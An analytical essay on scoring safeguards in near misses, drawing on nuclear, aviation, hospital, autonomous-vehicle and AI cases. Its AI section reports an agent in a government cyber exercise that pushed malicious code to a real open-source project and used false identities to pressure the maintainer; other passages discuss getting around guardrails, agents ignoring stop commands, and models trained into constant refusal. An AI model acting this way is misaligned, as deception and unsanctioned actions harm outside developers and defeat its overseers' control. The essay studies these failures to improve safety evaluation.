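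The diesel generators worked, but the score includes the chance that they could have failed. About 35% of the total comes from a sequence in which both generators fail, both high-pressure injection systems fail, and the operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. If the score gave full credit for everything that worked, the risk would be zero for this event and any other that ended without damage.

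The NRC also credited portable generators and pumps that stayed in storage. The plant's owner could have moved them into position after the storm passed but decided not to. The NRC reduced the credit in two ways. It assumed a one-in-100 chance that operators would fail to declare the kind of power loss that calls for this equipment, and it assumed that the equipment would fail three times as often as permanently installed equipment. The first assumption accounts for whether operators recognize the need for the equipment, which the reactor indicators leave out, but the figure is a standard value in the model, not a measurement of how this crew performed. The threefold failure rate was probably too low for the pumps, since a review by Idaho National Laboratory had found portable pumps at least eight times as likely to fail to start as permanently installed ones.

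Without the portable equipment, the result would have been about ten times higher, well above the threshold for a significant precursor. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gave a preliminary figure of 1 × 10⁻³, exactly at that threshold. The NRC changed how it credited the recovery of outside power after the plant's owner and an industry group commented. A score based on estimated probabilities still involves judgment, but critics can find that judgment and change it.

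The same analysis includes a fire pump that was out for maintenance when the storm hit. Operators could have cleared the tags and restored it within an hour. Under the reactor indicators, a system could lose all its credit because tags had to be cleared. In this analysis, the NRC instead assumed that operators would fail to connect the fire pump one time in ten. It also assumed that a crew that failed to do this would also fail to set up the portable pump, so it did not give the portable pump full independent credit. The aviation weights do not correct for this kind of dependence.

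To be this precise, the NRC needed a detailed risk model of the individual plant, and it finished the analysis almost seven months after the storm. An aviation authority with a short report of a near miss usually couldn't do the same, so fixed weights are a reasonable way to do a first sort, but a poor basis for a final judgment on a serious event.

### An AI near miss

The aviation reasoning can be applied to an AI incident only as an illustration, because nobody has calibrated the weights for software. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 trials of AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten trials. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed a change containing malicious code to a real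 open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

It is hard to say which safeguard stopped the event. AISI credits human review. Reuters (2026) reported that the first warning came from a computer science student looking for projects to improve his résumé. The agent's replies made him doubt himself, but he checked again and stood by his warning, and the project's creator eventually rejected the change. Reuters couldn't reach the creator, so nobody outside the project knows whether the review would have caught the code without the student. The stopping barrier was the project's own vigilance if the review would have caught it anyway, and otherwise something closer to what the aviation scheme calls providence.

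The evidence for the other safeguards is uneven:

| Safeguard | Evidence from the event | Aviation label |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own restraint | The agent went ahead | Failed known |
| The developer's filters against cyber misuse | AISI had switched them off for the test | No credit |
| Limits on internet access | AISI had deliberately left access open | No credit |
| Monitoring built to watch the test as it ran | It did not exist | No credit |
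| Review of the proposed change | The maintainer rejected it after a warning | Stopped |
| AISI's general security monitoring | It raised an alert on July 28, after the agent had acted | Remaining, but late |
| Checks by people who use the software | None | Remaining assumed, at best |

A generous analyst could count the review as awareness (2), the general monitoring as a warning system (3), users' checks as late recovery (1) and luck as protection (1). The sum is 7 and the digit 4, as in the aviation example. But the monitoring does not really meet the scheme's definition of a warning barrier. Although it worked, and AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, it detected unusual data leaving AISI's systems, not an attack on outsiders, and the unsanctioned behavior had begun on July 25. If the maintainer had accepted the code before the alert, monitoring could have limited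 the damage but not prevented it. Without the monitoring, the sum is 4 and the digit 2. There is no evidence for the users' checks or the luck, and removing them as well lowers the sum to 2 and the digit to 1.

The lowest digit best fits AISI's own assessment that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The student's warning is a good reason to value public review of code, but a safety case can't rely on a stranger reading the code at the right moment.

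Filters that were switched off shouldn't improve the score of this event, because they couldn't have caught anything. To be fair to the developer, whose filters normally run, an estimate of the public product's risk should count them according to how often they work. AISI stresses that the public can't get the models in the configurations it tested. But it also warns that harm may arise in internal research and privileged-access settings, where a developer or tester may have turned the filters off.

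The NRC's method would replace the labels with the probability that a maintainer under this kind of pressure approves malicious code. The July event provides almost no basis for estimating that probability, because the maintainer had help and because even a maintainer who would approve half of all such changes has an even chance of rejecting any one of them.

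## The case for counting only use

The aviation weights and the NRC's precursor calculations give credit for safeguards that never acted, so they depend on estimates of what those safeguards would have done. An evaluator can avoid these estimates by crediting a safeguard only for the events in which it acted. The simplest argument for this rule is that an unused safeguard protected nobody. If a nurse programs a pump without its dose-checking software, the patient is no safer than one in a hospital that never bought the software.

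Counting only use also relies on better evidence. Use leaves a record, such as a log entry for a filter run or an agent's request for approval. An evaluator has to infer readiness from maintenance records, design documents or past performance, because it concerns something that has not happened. The organization claiming readiness also often has a stake in the score.

### Dose checking that staff can bypass

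Hospitals already measure use this way. A smart infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein and compares the programmed dose with limits the hospital has stored in a "drug library". Staff can skip this check by running the pump in basic mode. The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), a safety alert from the main accreditor of US hospitals, gives the example of a worker on a busy floor who enters the wrong flow rate without using the library and seriously injures a patient. It cites a study in which bypassing the pump or the library accounted for about 10% of infusion errors and policy violations.

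Hospitals therefore track "compliance", the share of infusions that staff program through the software, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends at least 95%. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff used the software for 96.1% of them, which left about 542,000 infusions without a dose check. Compliance ranged from 73.2% to 99.3% across the datasets.

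Other hospitals have done much worse. AHRQ PSNet's *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (2024) summarizes a project at a pediatric hospital where staff initially used the software for only 46% of infusions. An evaluator relying on an inventory of the hospital's pumps would have credited the software for every infusion. The evaluator also could not have guessed the figure from what a hospital owns. *Intravenous Smart Pump Drug Library Compliance*, a study of 44 hospitals, found significant differences between hospital systems and a correlation with the type of pump.

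Compliance is a good measure of use because it has a clear denominator. With few exceptions, every infusion calls for the check, so nobody has to decide afterward whether a particular patient needed it. But high compliance doesn't mean that staff heed the software. In the data that Souza and colleagues analyzed, there was about one alert for every three infusions. Staff could override most of these alerts, and they overrode 96.4% of those (3.7 million of 3.8 million). The override rate was 96.3% at institutions that met the 95% compliance target and 96.9% at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

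Many of the overrides were probably right. A nurse who deliberately raises a dose in steps will set off an alert at each large step and should carry on. The data include nothing about the drugs or the patients, so they cannot show how many of the 3.7 million overrides were mistakes.

The count of successes is uncertain too. Souza and colleagues count about 426,000 "good catches", alerts after which staff changed the programming, and 68% of these came from hard limits, which staff cannot override. But the Joint Commission explains that a clinician who meets a hard limit can either enter a dose within the limits or reprogram the pump in basic mode. Souza and colleagues count every hard-limit alert as a catch, so their total may include some infusions that went ahead without the software. All of them work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and their data come from a single pump platform.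 Their numbers still support their modest conclusion that high compliance alone does not show that the pumps are working well.

### Brakes that Uber had switched off

A safeguard can also be installed and working but switched off when it is needed. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself hit and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, identifies the vehicle as a modified Volvo SUV. Volvo had equipped it with a forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber deactivated both whenever its own system was driving, although they still worked when a person drove.

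An inspector who drove the car manually would therefore have found the brakes in order, and a score based on that inspection would have credited a safeguard that could not act in self-driving mode, the mode Uber was testing. In a statement to the US Senate, the NTSB concluded that Uber had deactivated the Volvo systems without replacing their full capabilities, which "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk of testing on public roads. The statement labeled its findings on the crash as a draft until the board adopted the final report. The conclusion about redundancy holds whether or not the Volvo's brakes would have saved this pedestrian, because it concerns the protection that Uber removed.

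Uber gave two reasons for the decision. According to Streetsblog (2019), company officials said that Volvo had designed the braking for a human driver and that Uber could not build its own system on top of it at the time. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, on the board's preliminary report, cites Uber's explanation that it did not enable emergency braking under computer control because it wanted to avoid erratic driving. Both may be sound engineering reasons, but the decision left the human operator as the main remaining protection. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult their job would be.

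Supporters of crediting availability can fairly answer that the brakes were not available while Uber's system was driving. The Tempe crash is therefore a stronger argument against crediting installed equipment than against crediting availability. An evaluator who counted only use would have avoided the mistake even without asking about driving modes, because the Volvo brakes would have had no activations to count. But the same rule would have given no credit to working brakes on a car that had never encountered a hazard.

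### Proof that a guardrail ran

A developer may say that a guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's inputs, outputs or actions, screens every answer, but people who use the agent over the internet can't see whether it does. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a synthesis of 24 sources on agents, points out that benchmark scores often don't reflect this problem and that users may need evidence that the guardrail ran before the agent responded or acted.

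Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that produces such evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, a section of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and that can issue signed statements about the code inside it. The proof works as follows:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into the environment. The environment computes a measurement *m*, a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one line of the code.
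2. The developer then loads the private agent. The wrapper passes the user's input *x* to the agent, applies the guardrail and returns the response *r*.
3. The environment signs a document that contains *m* and a second fingerprint, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the document to this particular exchange.
4. The user checks the signature against the platform's public key, compares *m* with the fingerprint of the published code, and recomputes *d* from the input and the response.

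If all three checks succeed, the user knows that the named guardrail handled this exchange, and the developer has not had to reveal how the agent works. The researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Running the guardrail and the agent inside the environment made them 25 to 38% slower, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

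This is very good evidence of use, because it does not depend on the developer's word, but it is poor evidence of protection. One of the guardrails in the experiments, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of test conversations. The response to each unsafe message it missed could still come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. About four in ten of the messages it flagged were harmless.

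A dishonest developer can widen the gap by practicing against the guardrail, whose code is public, until a harmful answer gets through. The environment does not measure the private agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the environment might also get around the guardrail through a flaw in the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to text prompts, which cannot execute anything. Users also have to trust the cloud provider and any outside services. In the experiments, the Llama Guard model ran on an outside service, so the proof covered the code that called the model but not the model's own computation. The researchers say that nobody should advertise the proof as proof of safety.

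The proof establishes two steps in the chain from demand to prevented harm, that the guardrail was present and that something triggered it, but not that the guardrail recognized a danger or could stop it. Because this guardrail runs on every response, its rate of use is 100% whether users ask for recipes or for weapons, so the rate by itself does not show how much harm the guardrail prevents.

### When use is a bad sign

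In some industries a safeguard's activation counts against its owner. When a reactor scrams, the safeguard has worked, but something has usually gone wrong first. A rule that gave a plant credit for each scram would give the best score to the plant with the most trouble. The NRC does the reverse. One of its indicators counts unplanned scrams against a plant:

scram rate = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ hours critical in those quarters) × 7,000

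A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, and 7,000 hours is about a year of operation. Refineries and chemical plants have a similar measure. The American Petroleum Institute's guideline on safety indicators, RP 754, counts "demands on safety systems" against a plant in its Tier 3.

These indicators use safeguard activations to estimate how often dangerous situations arise. This works well when a fixed safety path triggers them, because nobody can improve the score by choosing not to activate the safeguard. But operators can also scram a reactor by hand, and counting those scrams penalizes a decision they should feel free to make.

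American plant owners raised this problem with the NRC in 2000, as the new indicators were coming into use. According to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), some industry representatives feared that counting manual scrams would send the wrong message to managers and operators, who might then hesitate to scram the reactor manually when necessary. The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead, meaning any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions, by whatever means, that took the reactor from criticality to a shutdown state within 15 minutes. A parallel change applied to the indicator for scrams with a loss of normal heat removal.

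Volunteer plants tested the new definitions for six months from October 2000, and the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reports the outcome. The old and new versions of the main indicator counted the same eight scrams during the trial. But NRC staff also reviewed all 92 scrams that the industry had reported in 2000 before the trial, and found 13 that plants would probably not have reported under the new definition. A simple clarification would have made six of these reportable. The working group of NRC and industry representatives tried to write one for the other seven but could not.

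The replacement also didn't solve the problem that had prompted it. A manual scram would normally still have counted as a shutdown, so an operator worried about the score had the same reason to hesitate. The NRC concluded that the change would probably increase the potential for unintended consequences and kept the existing indicator. It didn't explain how, but one possibility is that a crew could have kept a shutdown out of the count by slowing it past the 15-minute limit.

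Neither NRC document cites a case in which an operator held back from a scram to protect a score. The industry's fear was plausible, but the trial had only eight scrams in six months, far too few to confirm it or rule it out. The dispute does show that renaming the event cannot remove the incentive to hold back as long as the score penalizes the protective action. A score could instead penalize the abnormal condition that called for the scram and treat a prompt manual scram as the correct response. The operator would then gain nothing by waiting, provided that someone recorded the condition whether or not the operator scrammed the reactor.

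### When use is needless

If each use of a safeguard earns points, an agent has an incentive to overuse safeguards. It can collect points by asking for approval before every trivial step, or by giving up on every task. An experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows how badly this can go when the credit is a training reward. Arora, Liu and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a fixed amount *c* between them for a safe fallback, such as admitting that it did not know or undoing its changes.

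In theory, this reward is sensible. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns *p* on average, and the fallback earns *c*, so the model does best by attempting a task when *p* is greater than *c* and falling back when *p* is smaller. With *c* = 0.3, it should use the fallback only when its chance of success is below 30%.

The researchers first tried this in a maze, with a small neural network that was not a language model. The network could head for a goal, which it had to reach within 50 steps, or go to a safe square by a passage that was always clear. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. They trained the network with standard methods and varied the reward for the safe square:

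| Reward for the fallback | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Its use of the fallback fell toward zero |
| 0.2 | It kept some ability to reach the goal but soon stopped improving |
| 0.3 and every higher value tested | It quickly went to the safe square every time and stopped solving mazes |

Arora and colleagues conclude that a fixed reward *c* for falling back produces useful behavior only within a narrow range. Training collapses at higher rewards because a network early in training rarely reaches the goal. If its success rate is below *c*, falling back earns more on average, even in mazes that it could soon have learned to solve. Once it always falls back, it gets no practice. They also prove that under standard methods the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability of doing anything else. As the share of fallbacks rises from 99% to 99.9%, the bound on the signal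 drops about tenfold, so it becomes steadily harder for training to change the network's behavior.

It would be too strong to conclude that any reward for using a safeguard ruins a model. Arora and colleagues replaced the objective with one that keeps its training signal near these extremes:

objective = (1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error)

The first term becomes hugely negative if the model stops succeeding, so constant fallback is no longer a good strategy. Language models were trained with this objective to abstain on mathematics problems. On AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with training that rewarded success alone.

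These figures also imply that the cautious model declined at least 73% of the problems. Most of these refusals replaced wrong answers, since the model got about 79% of the problems wrong without the fallback. A reader who saw only the refusal rate would therefore think the model was needlessly avoiding problems.

The maze result is better evidence about training than about evaluation, because a published safety score is not a training reward and will not drive a model to constant refusal within a few updates. But developers train and select models to do well on the measures people watch, so a score that counts uses of a safeguard would push developers toward models that use it more, whether or not the use is needed.

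### Use per demand, with needless use beside it

A better measure keeps the observed facts about use but relates them to need. It has two parts:

use per demand = demands on which the safeguard was used ÷ all demands

needless use = other situations in which it was used ÷ all situations without a demand

Suppose two agents each work through 1,000 tasks, of which 100 require a person's approval. The numbers are invented.

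| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval in total | 135 | 135 |
| Requests on the 100 tasks that required approval | 90 | 35 |
| Requests on the other 900 tasks | 45 | 100 |
| Use per demand | 90% | 35% |
| Needless use | 5% | about 11% |

A plain count of requests rates the agents equal, although Agent B went ahead without required approval on 65 tasks and Agent A on only 10. The two rates also make it possible to spot the two easy ways to cheat, which are always asking (100% on both rates) and never asking (zero on both).

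Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a robot that makes a safe stop when it has no permitted action left, and may then back up, plan again or call a person. They argue that a system that is "safe only because it stops constantly" is not useful, so they want evaluators to report how often the robot resorts to these fallbacks alongside its collision rate. This would catch a robot that hardly moves. But the frequency of stops includes both stops that prevented a collision and stops that prevented nothing, so evaluators must also measure whether each stop was needed.

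Needless use of a safeguard affects safety as well as convenience, especially if the safeguard is rarely needed. If only one task in 1,000 required approval, Agent A, at its current rates, would make 90 necessary requests and about 5,000 unnecessary ones in 100,000 tasks, a ratio of roughly 55 unnecessary requests to each necessary one. The person answering them would probably soon start approving without reading. Among the infusion-pump alerts that staff could dismiss, they dismissed about 27 for each one they acted on. According to AHRQ PSNet, alert fatigue can lead staff to resist the software and adopt unsafe workarounds. At the pediatric hospital, updating the drug library produced both the largest drop in alerts and the largest rise in compliance. Cutting needless activations may therefore be one of the better ways to get people to use a safeguard when they need it.

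Both rates require someone to identify the demands, and the safeguard's own log isn't enough for this. It contains the alerts the pump raised but not the dangerous doses it failed to flag, and it doesn't show which overrides were mistakes. Some AI benchmarks solve this problem by labeling in advance the tasks that need a safeguard. In ordinary operation, an evaluator would have to review a random sample of cases, including cases where nobody used the safeguard and nothing went wrong. People whose score depends on the rate should not do the review, because leaving out a missed demand improves the rate.

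Counting only use is also unreliable when there are few observations. The NRC publishes no scram rate for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in four quarters, because a single shutdown could then push the plant over the threshold. A rate per demand is just as unreliable when there are few demands. An agent that asks for help on only 37% of demands will still ask on three out of three about one time in 20, so a perfect record over three demands is weak evidence of reliability. A safeguard that has never faced a demand has no rate. Counting only use gives the same zero to an emergency shutdown that nobody has yet needed and to one with a cut wire, and more record-keeping can't distinguish them until someone tries them.

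## The case for crediting tested response to a demand

Refineries and chemical plants have many shutdown systems that they may not need for decades. Engineers credit each system according to its probability of failure on demand. If that probability is one in 100, they may divide the estimated frequency of the accident it guards against by 100, even if the system has never acted outside a test. They have to support the probability with regular proof tests of the idle equipment.

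IEC 61508 sets out this approach in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industry. For safeguards that act only occasionally, the standards define four integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the last. The lowest requires fewer than one failure in 10 demands, and the highest requires fewer than one in 10,000. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, nobody may claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands, however good the equipment is.

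### From test interval to probability of failure

Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a storage tank in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. A control system regulates the filling, and a fixed safety path with its own level sensor, logic unit and shutdown valve stops the flow if the control system fails. Some faults in this path are noticed at once, but others, such as a shutdown valve seized open, stay hidden until someone tests the valve or needs it.

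Suppose that hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that a test every τ hours finds all of them and leaves the equipment as good as new. The average probability of failure then follows in three steps:

1. The equipment works immediately after a test. After *t* hours, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small.
2. This probability therefore rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next.
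3. A demand can come at any time in the interval, so the chance that it finds the equipment broken is the average height of the line, which is half its final height.

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ ÷ 2

With two hidden faults per million hours and a test once a year (8,760 hours), λτ is 0.0175 and the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.009, or one failure in 114 demands. By this measure, the equipment reaches the second integrity level. If the owner tests it only every two years, the average doubles to about 0.018 and the equipment drops to the lowest level, even though its parts are the same.

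An average of 0.009 corresponds to about 77 hours of hidden downtime a year, but the actual downtime is concentrated in a few years. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 yearly tests will pass before one finds a fault. The operator of a plant with one such component could therefore go a generation without learning whether the assumed failure rate was right. With 25 components, an operator can expect a failed test about every second year, which is why operators pool their records.

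### When did the fault begin?

The same reasoning supports a convention in nuclear power. Sometimes a test finds a safety system broken and nobody can establish when it broke. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2001 guideline, the owner then counts half the time since the last successful test or operation as exposure to the fault. If 24 months have passed, the owner reports 8,760 hours. The owner may not make the more flattering assumption that the equipment broke when the fault was found, and the estimate is capped at three years.

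Half the interval is the right average for a single component with a constant failure rate, because the fault is equally likely to have begun at any time in the interval. It is too long for a system with a spare, because two faults have to occur before the system fails. Lundteigen and Rausand show that a system that needs two of its three components is broken, on average, for only the last third of the interval. Half can also be too short, for example when a technician left a valve in the wrong position after the last test and the system was broken for the whole interval. The guideline therefore requires owners to investigate before they use the halfway estimate.

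The guideline excluded these estimated hours from the unavailability score. Owners reported them in a comment field, and NRC inspectors judged how serious they were. One reason may have been how much they would have changed the score. In an auxiliary feedwater system with two trains, each needed for 24,000 hours in three years, a single halfway estimate of 8,760 hours would add 18 percentage points to the average unavailability, and the red band began at 12%. Leaving the hours out kept the indicator stable, but the faults that had probably been hidden longest then had no effect on the number the public saw.

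### What the formula leaves out

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, restricts the formula to safeguards that face at most one demand a year and at most two per proof test. A reactor shutdown system meets these conditions, but a content filter that screens thousands of dangerous requests a day does not. The filter's evaluators would do better to count its failures directly.

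The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test in the example finds only 80% of hidden faults, perhaps because technicians move the valve without checking that it seals, and the rest remain until the next overhaul, which happens every ten years. The average probability of failure nearly triples, from 0.009 to about 0.025, while the test log still shows a pass almost every year.

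Software adds a difficulty that no test interval can remove, since a program can be available and still respond wrongly. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* counts both kinds of failure. If *U* is the probability that it is unavailable and *q* is the probability that it responds wrongly when available, then

probability of failure on demand = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *q*

A stop button for an AI agent can fail because its connection is down or because the agent carries on after receiving the command. If the connection is down 0.9% of the time and the agent carries on after 5% of the stop commands it receives (both figures are invented), the button fails on almost 6% of demands. Checking the connection every week instead of every year would hardly change that, because most of the failures come from the agent's response. To test that response, the evaluator has to press the button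 while an agent is working.

### What counts as an independent layer

Most plants have several safeguards against the same accident, and engineers often combine their credit through layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often something happens that could lead to the accident, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British guide to preventing tank overflows, shows how to estimate the first number. If workers perform a task once a week and make a particular error one time in 100, the error happens 0.52 times a year. Suppose this error overfills a tank only if two safeguards both fail: an operator's response to an alarm, which fails one time in 10, and the automatic shutdown, which fails with the probability of 0.009 calculated above. The estimated frequency of an overflow is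 then 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.009 per year, or about once in 2,000 years. Without the safeguards it would be about once in two years, so the rules for which safeguards the calculation can include matter a great deal.

*Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* gives three criteria for an independent protection layer: effectiveness, independence and auditability. The analysis normally settles the first two, but companies often ignore auditability until someone has to do the audit. The consultancy Primatech says auditability includes being able to check periodically that the layer achieves its claimed probability of failure. If two safeguards depend on each other and only one can be credited, it suggests crediting either the less reliable one, to be conservative, or the one that faces the demand first.

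It is hard to confirm that safeguards are independent without tracing how they work, and a list of equipment can make them seem independent when they are not. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a gasoline spill from a unit that recovers fuel vapor at storage terminals. The unit had overfill protection, protection against overheating and an emergency shutdown, but all three relied on its ordinary control system. When that system failed, it held the valves open and disabled the overfill protection. An inventory would have listed three safeguards, even though one malfunction could disable them all. HSE told operators to physically examine the equipment and compare their findings with the drawings and risk assessments.

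### How much credit a human response gets

The fuel-storage guide normally allows an operator's response to an alarm to reduce the estimated risk by no more than a factor of 10. The limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to operator, so even an excellent sensor can't raise the credit. To claim more, the owner must treat the alarm and the operator as a formal safety function under IEC 61511 and assess the chance of human error at each step. Even then, the guide advises against claiming safety integrity level 2 for any function that includes an operator's response.

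The operator must notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. The guide warns that a team in a meeting tends to find the right response obvious and to allow too little time for it. It recommends that the team consider new staff, and experienced staff who have never seen this alarm. At a well-run site, the alarm sounds so rarely that perhaps no one there has seen it, so operators need regular training or drills to stay familiar with the response.

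In the guide's example, fuel flows into a tank at up to 1,200 cubic meters an hour. If the operator needs five minutes to stop the flow, 100 cubic meters can enter in that time and raise the level by 20 centimeters, so the alarm must sound at least that far below the automatic shutdown point. If a realistic test showed that a new operator needs 20 minutes, the margin would have to be 80 centimeters. A drill can therefore show that an alarm sounds too late even though the sensor and siren work and the operator responds.

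The factor of 10 is a convention, and the right credit for a particular site may be higher or lower. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, notes that the two main American guidebooks on the method, from 2001 and 2015, both allow credit for human responses, but that many organizations resist it out of prejudice or distrust of their own analysts. It recommends using testing and refresher training to check that success rates are high enough. That seems a better way to address the distrust than refusing all credit, although a drill that everyone expects will probably overstate the success rate. The fuel-storage limit is also much stricter than the reactor indicators, which treat simple control-room recovery as almost certain, but only for actions that need no diagnosis.

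A second person who checks the first person's work can also receive credit, but the fuel-storage guide calls for a reason to expect the checker to notice an error that the first person missed. If nobody can give one, the two people count as completely dependent and the check gets no credit. The guide also warns that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work. Both concerns apply to a person who approves an AI agent's actions after reading only the agent's own summary. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its summary will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the approver is unlikely to notice it.

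### Equipment that people must fetch and connect

American nuclear plants also keep portable pumps and generators for emergencies when the installed ones fail. No installed safety system starts them, so the crew must decide they are needed, move them into place, connect them, start them and keep them running. The industry has a guideline, NEI 16-06, for crediting this equipment in risk estimates.

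The NRC's analysis of the 2020 storm at Duane Arnold shows how a regulator can grant this credit without a fixed path. The analysts separately estimated how likely the crew was to decide to use the machines and how likely the machines were to work. The resulting tenfold reduction in risk is also the most normally allowed under the fuel-storage guide for an operator answering an alarm.

Tests of such equipment tend to cover only the easiest step. Suppose that a crew correctly declares the emergency 99% of the time, gets a pump into position 95% of the time and connects it 95% of the time, and that the pump then starts and runs 97% of the time. These invented figures give an overall success rate of about 87%. A technician who starts the pump in its shed every month tests only the last step, and an evaluator who relied on that record would put the failure rate at 3% instead of 13%. A timed drill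 would test more of the steps, but staging one among fallen trees and in winds like those at Duane Arnold would be hard. The higher failure rates that Idaho National Laboratory found for portable pumps concern the machines and don't measure how well people would deliver and connect them.

### What 300 clean tests establish

If evaluators can stage many demands, they can estimate a safeguard's failure rate without knowing how it works. A safeguard that fails on a share *p* of demands has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of passing *n* independent demands in a row. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is about 0.049. A safeguard that fails on at least 1% of demands therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300, so 300 passes in a row support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

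The table shows how the required number of tests grows, based on figures from Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015).

| Claimed failure rate | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

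A test record with no failures is weaker evidence of future performance than it sounds. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, point out that a plant's owner can be highly confident that a system's failure rate is below some bound without knowing how likely the system is to get through its working life without failing. If an evaluator starts, as they do, by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 300 demands without a failure leave only about an even chance that the next 300 will also be free of failures.

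Littlewood and Wright considered the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The owner wanted to show with 99% confidence that it failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. Littlewood and Wright asked what should happen if the software fails during the test and the developer corrects the fault. Simply repeating the test would ignore the evidence from the failure. Under their method, if the software fails on the first demand, the corrected version must pass another 6,634. If it fails on the 1,000th, the corrected version must pass another 5,635, which is still more than the original test required. If it fails only at the end of the test, 2,033 more are enough, because the method also counts the earlier successes.

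Without such a rule, a developer can keep retaking the test until the filter passes. A filter that fails on one demand in 100 passes a 300-demand test about one time in 20, so it has an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A published result of "300 out of 300" is weak evidence unless readers know how many earlier runs the developer discarded.

Some engineers reject this kind of statistics for software because a program always fails on the same inputs, so its failures aren't random. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* answers that the arrival of those inputs can still be random. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies to two critics who called the approach "flawed" that their examples break the conditions the method requires. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but the method is valid only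 when those conditions hold, and they are demanding. The test demands must have the same distribution as future ones, the evaluator must detect every failure, and the software must start each demand from a known state. Nothing in the software's surroundings may interfere unnoticed. Ladkin's 2015 paper describes a program that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developer had been certain that it did not use GPS signals.

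### Why the inference is weaker for AI

AI safeguards have an advantage here because a developer can test a content filter with thousands of staged demands in an afternoon. Developers can therefore usually run enough tests, but it is difficult to make those tests representative.

Attackers are the clearest problem, because a safeguard's failure rate depends on the demands it receives, and attackers choose those demands. If each new attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 different attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then repeat the successful attempt, and the failure rate on those demands may approach 100%. Ladkin describes a similar case in ordinary software, where one rare combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode in which its safety function no longer works. The program's past record can look perfect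 if it doesn't include that combination. This is one reason for organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute to attack safeguards deliberately as well as sample ordinary requests, although even a determined attack shows only what those attackers found in the time they had.

Updates cause a different problem, because the tested system is no longer the one in use. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies, warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, since the model's behavior gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes and says that, for the most difficult one, no adequate methods are known for showing that a safety function reduces risk sufficiently. It says that deep-learning models are likely to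 fall into that class or the one below. Littlewood and Wright's method doesn't fully solve the problem of updates, because they deliberately ignored the possibility that a correction introduces a new fault. The cautious course is to start counting again after every update that could affect the safeguard, which is affordable for an automated filter but expensive for a safeguard that includes people.

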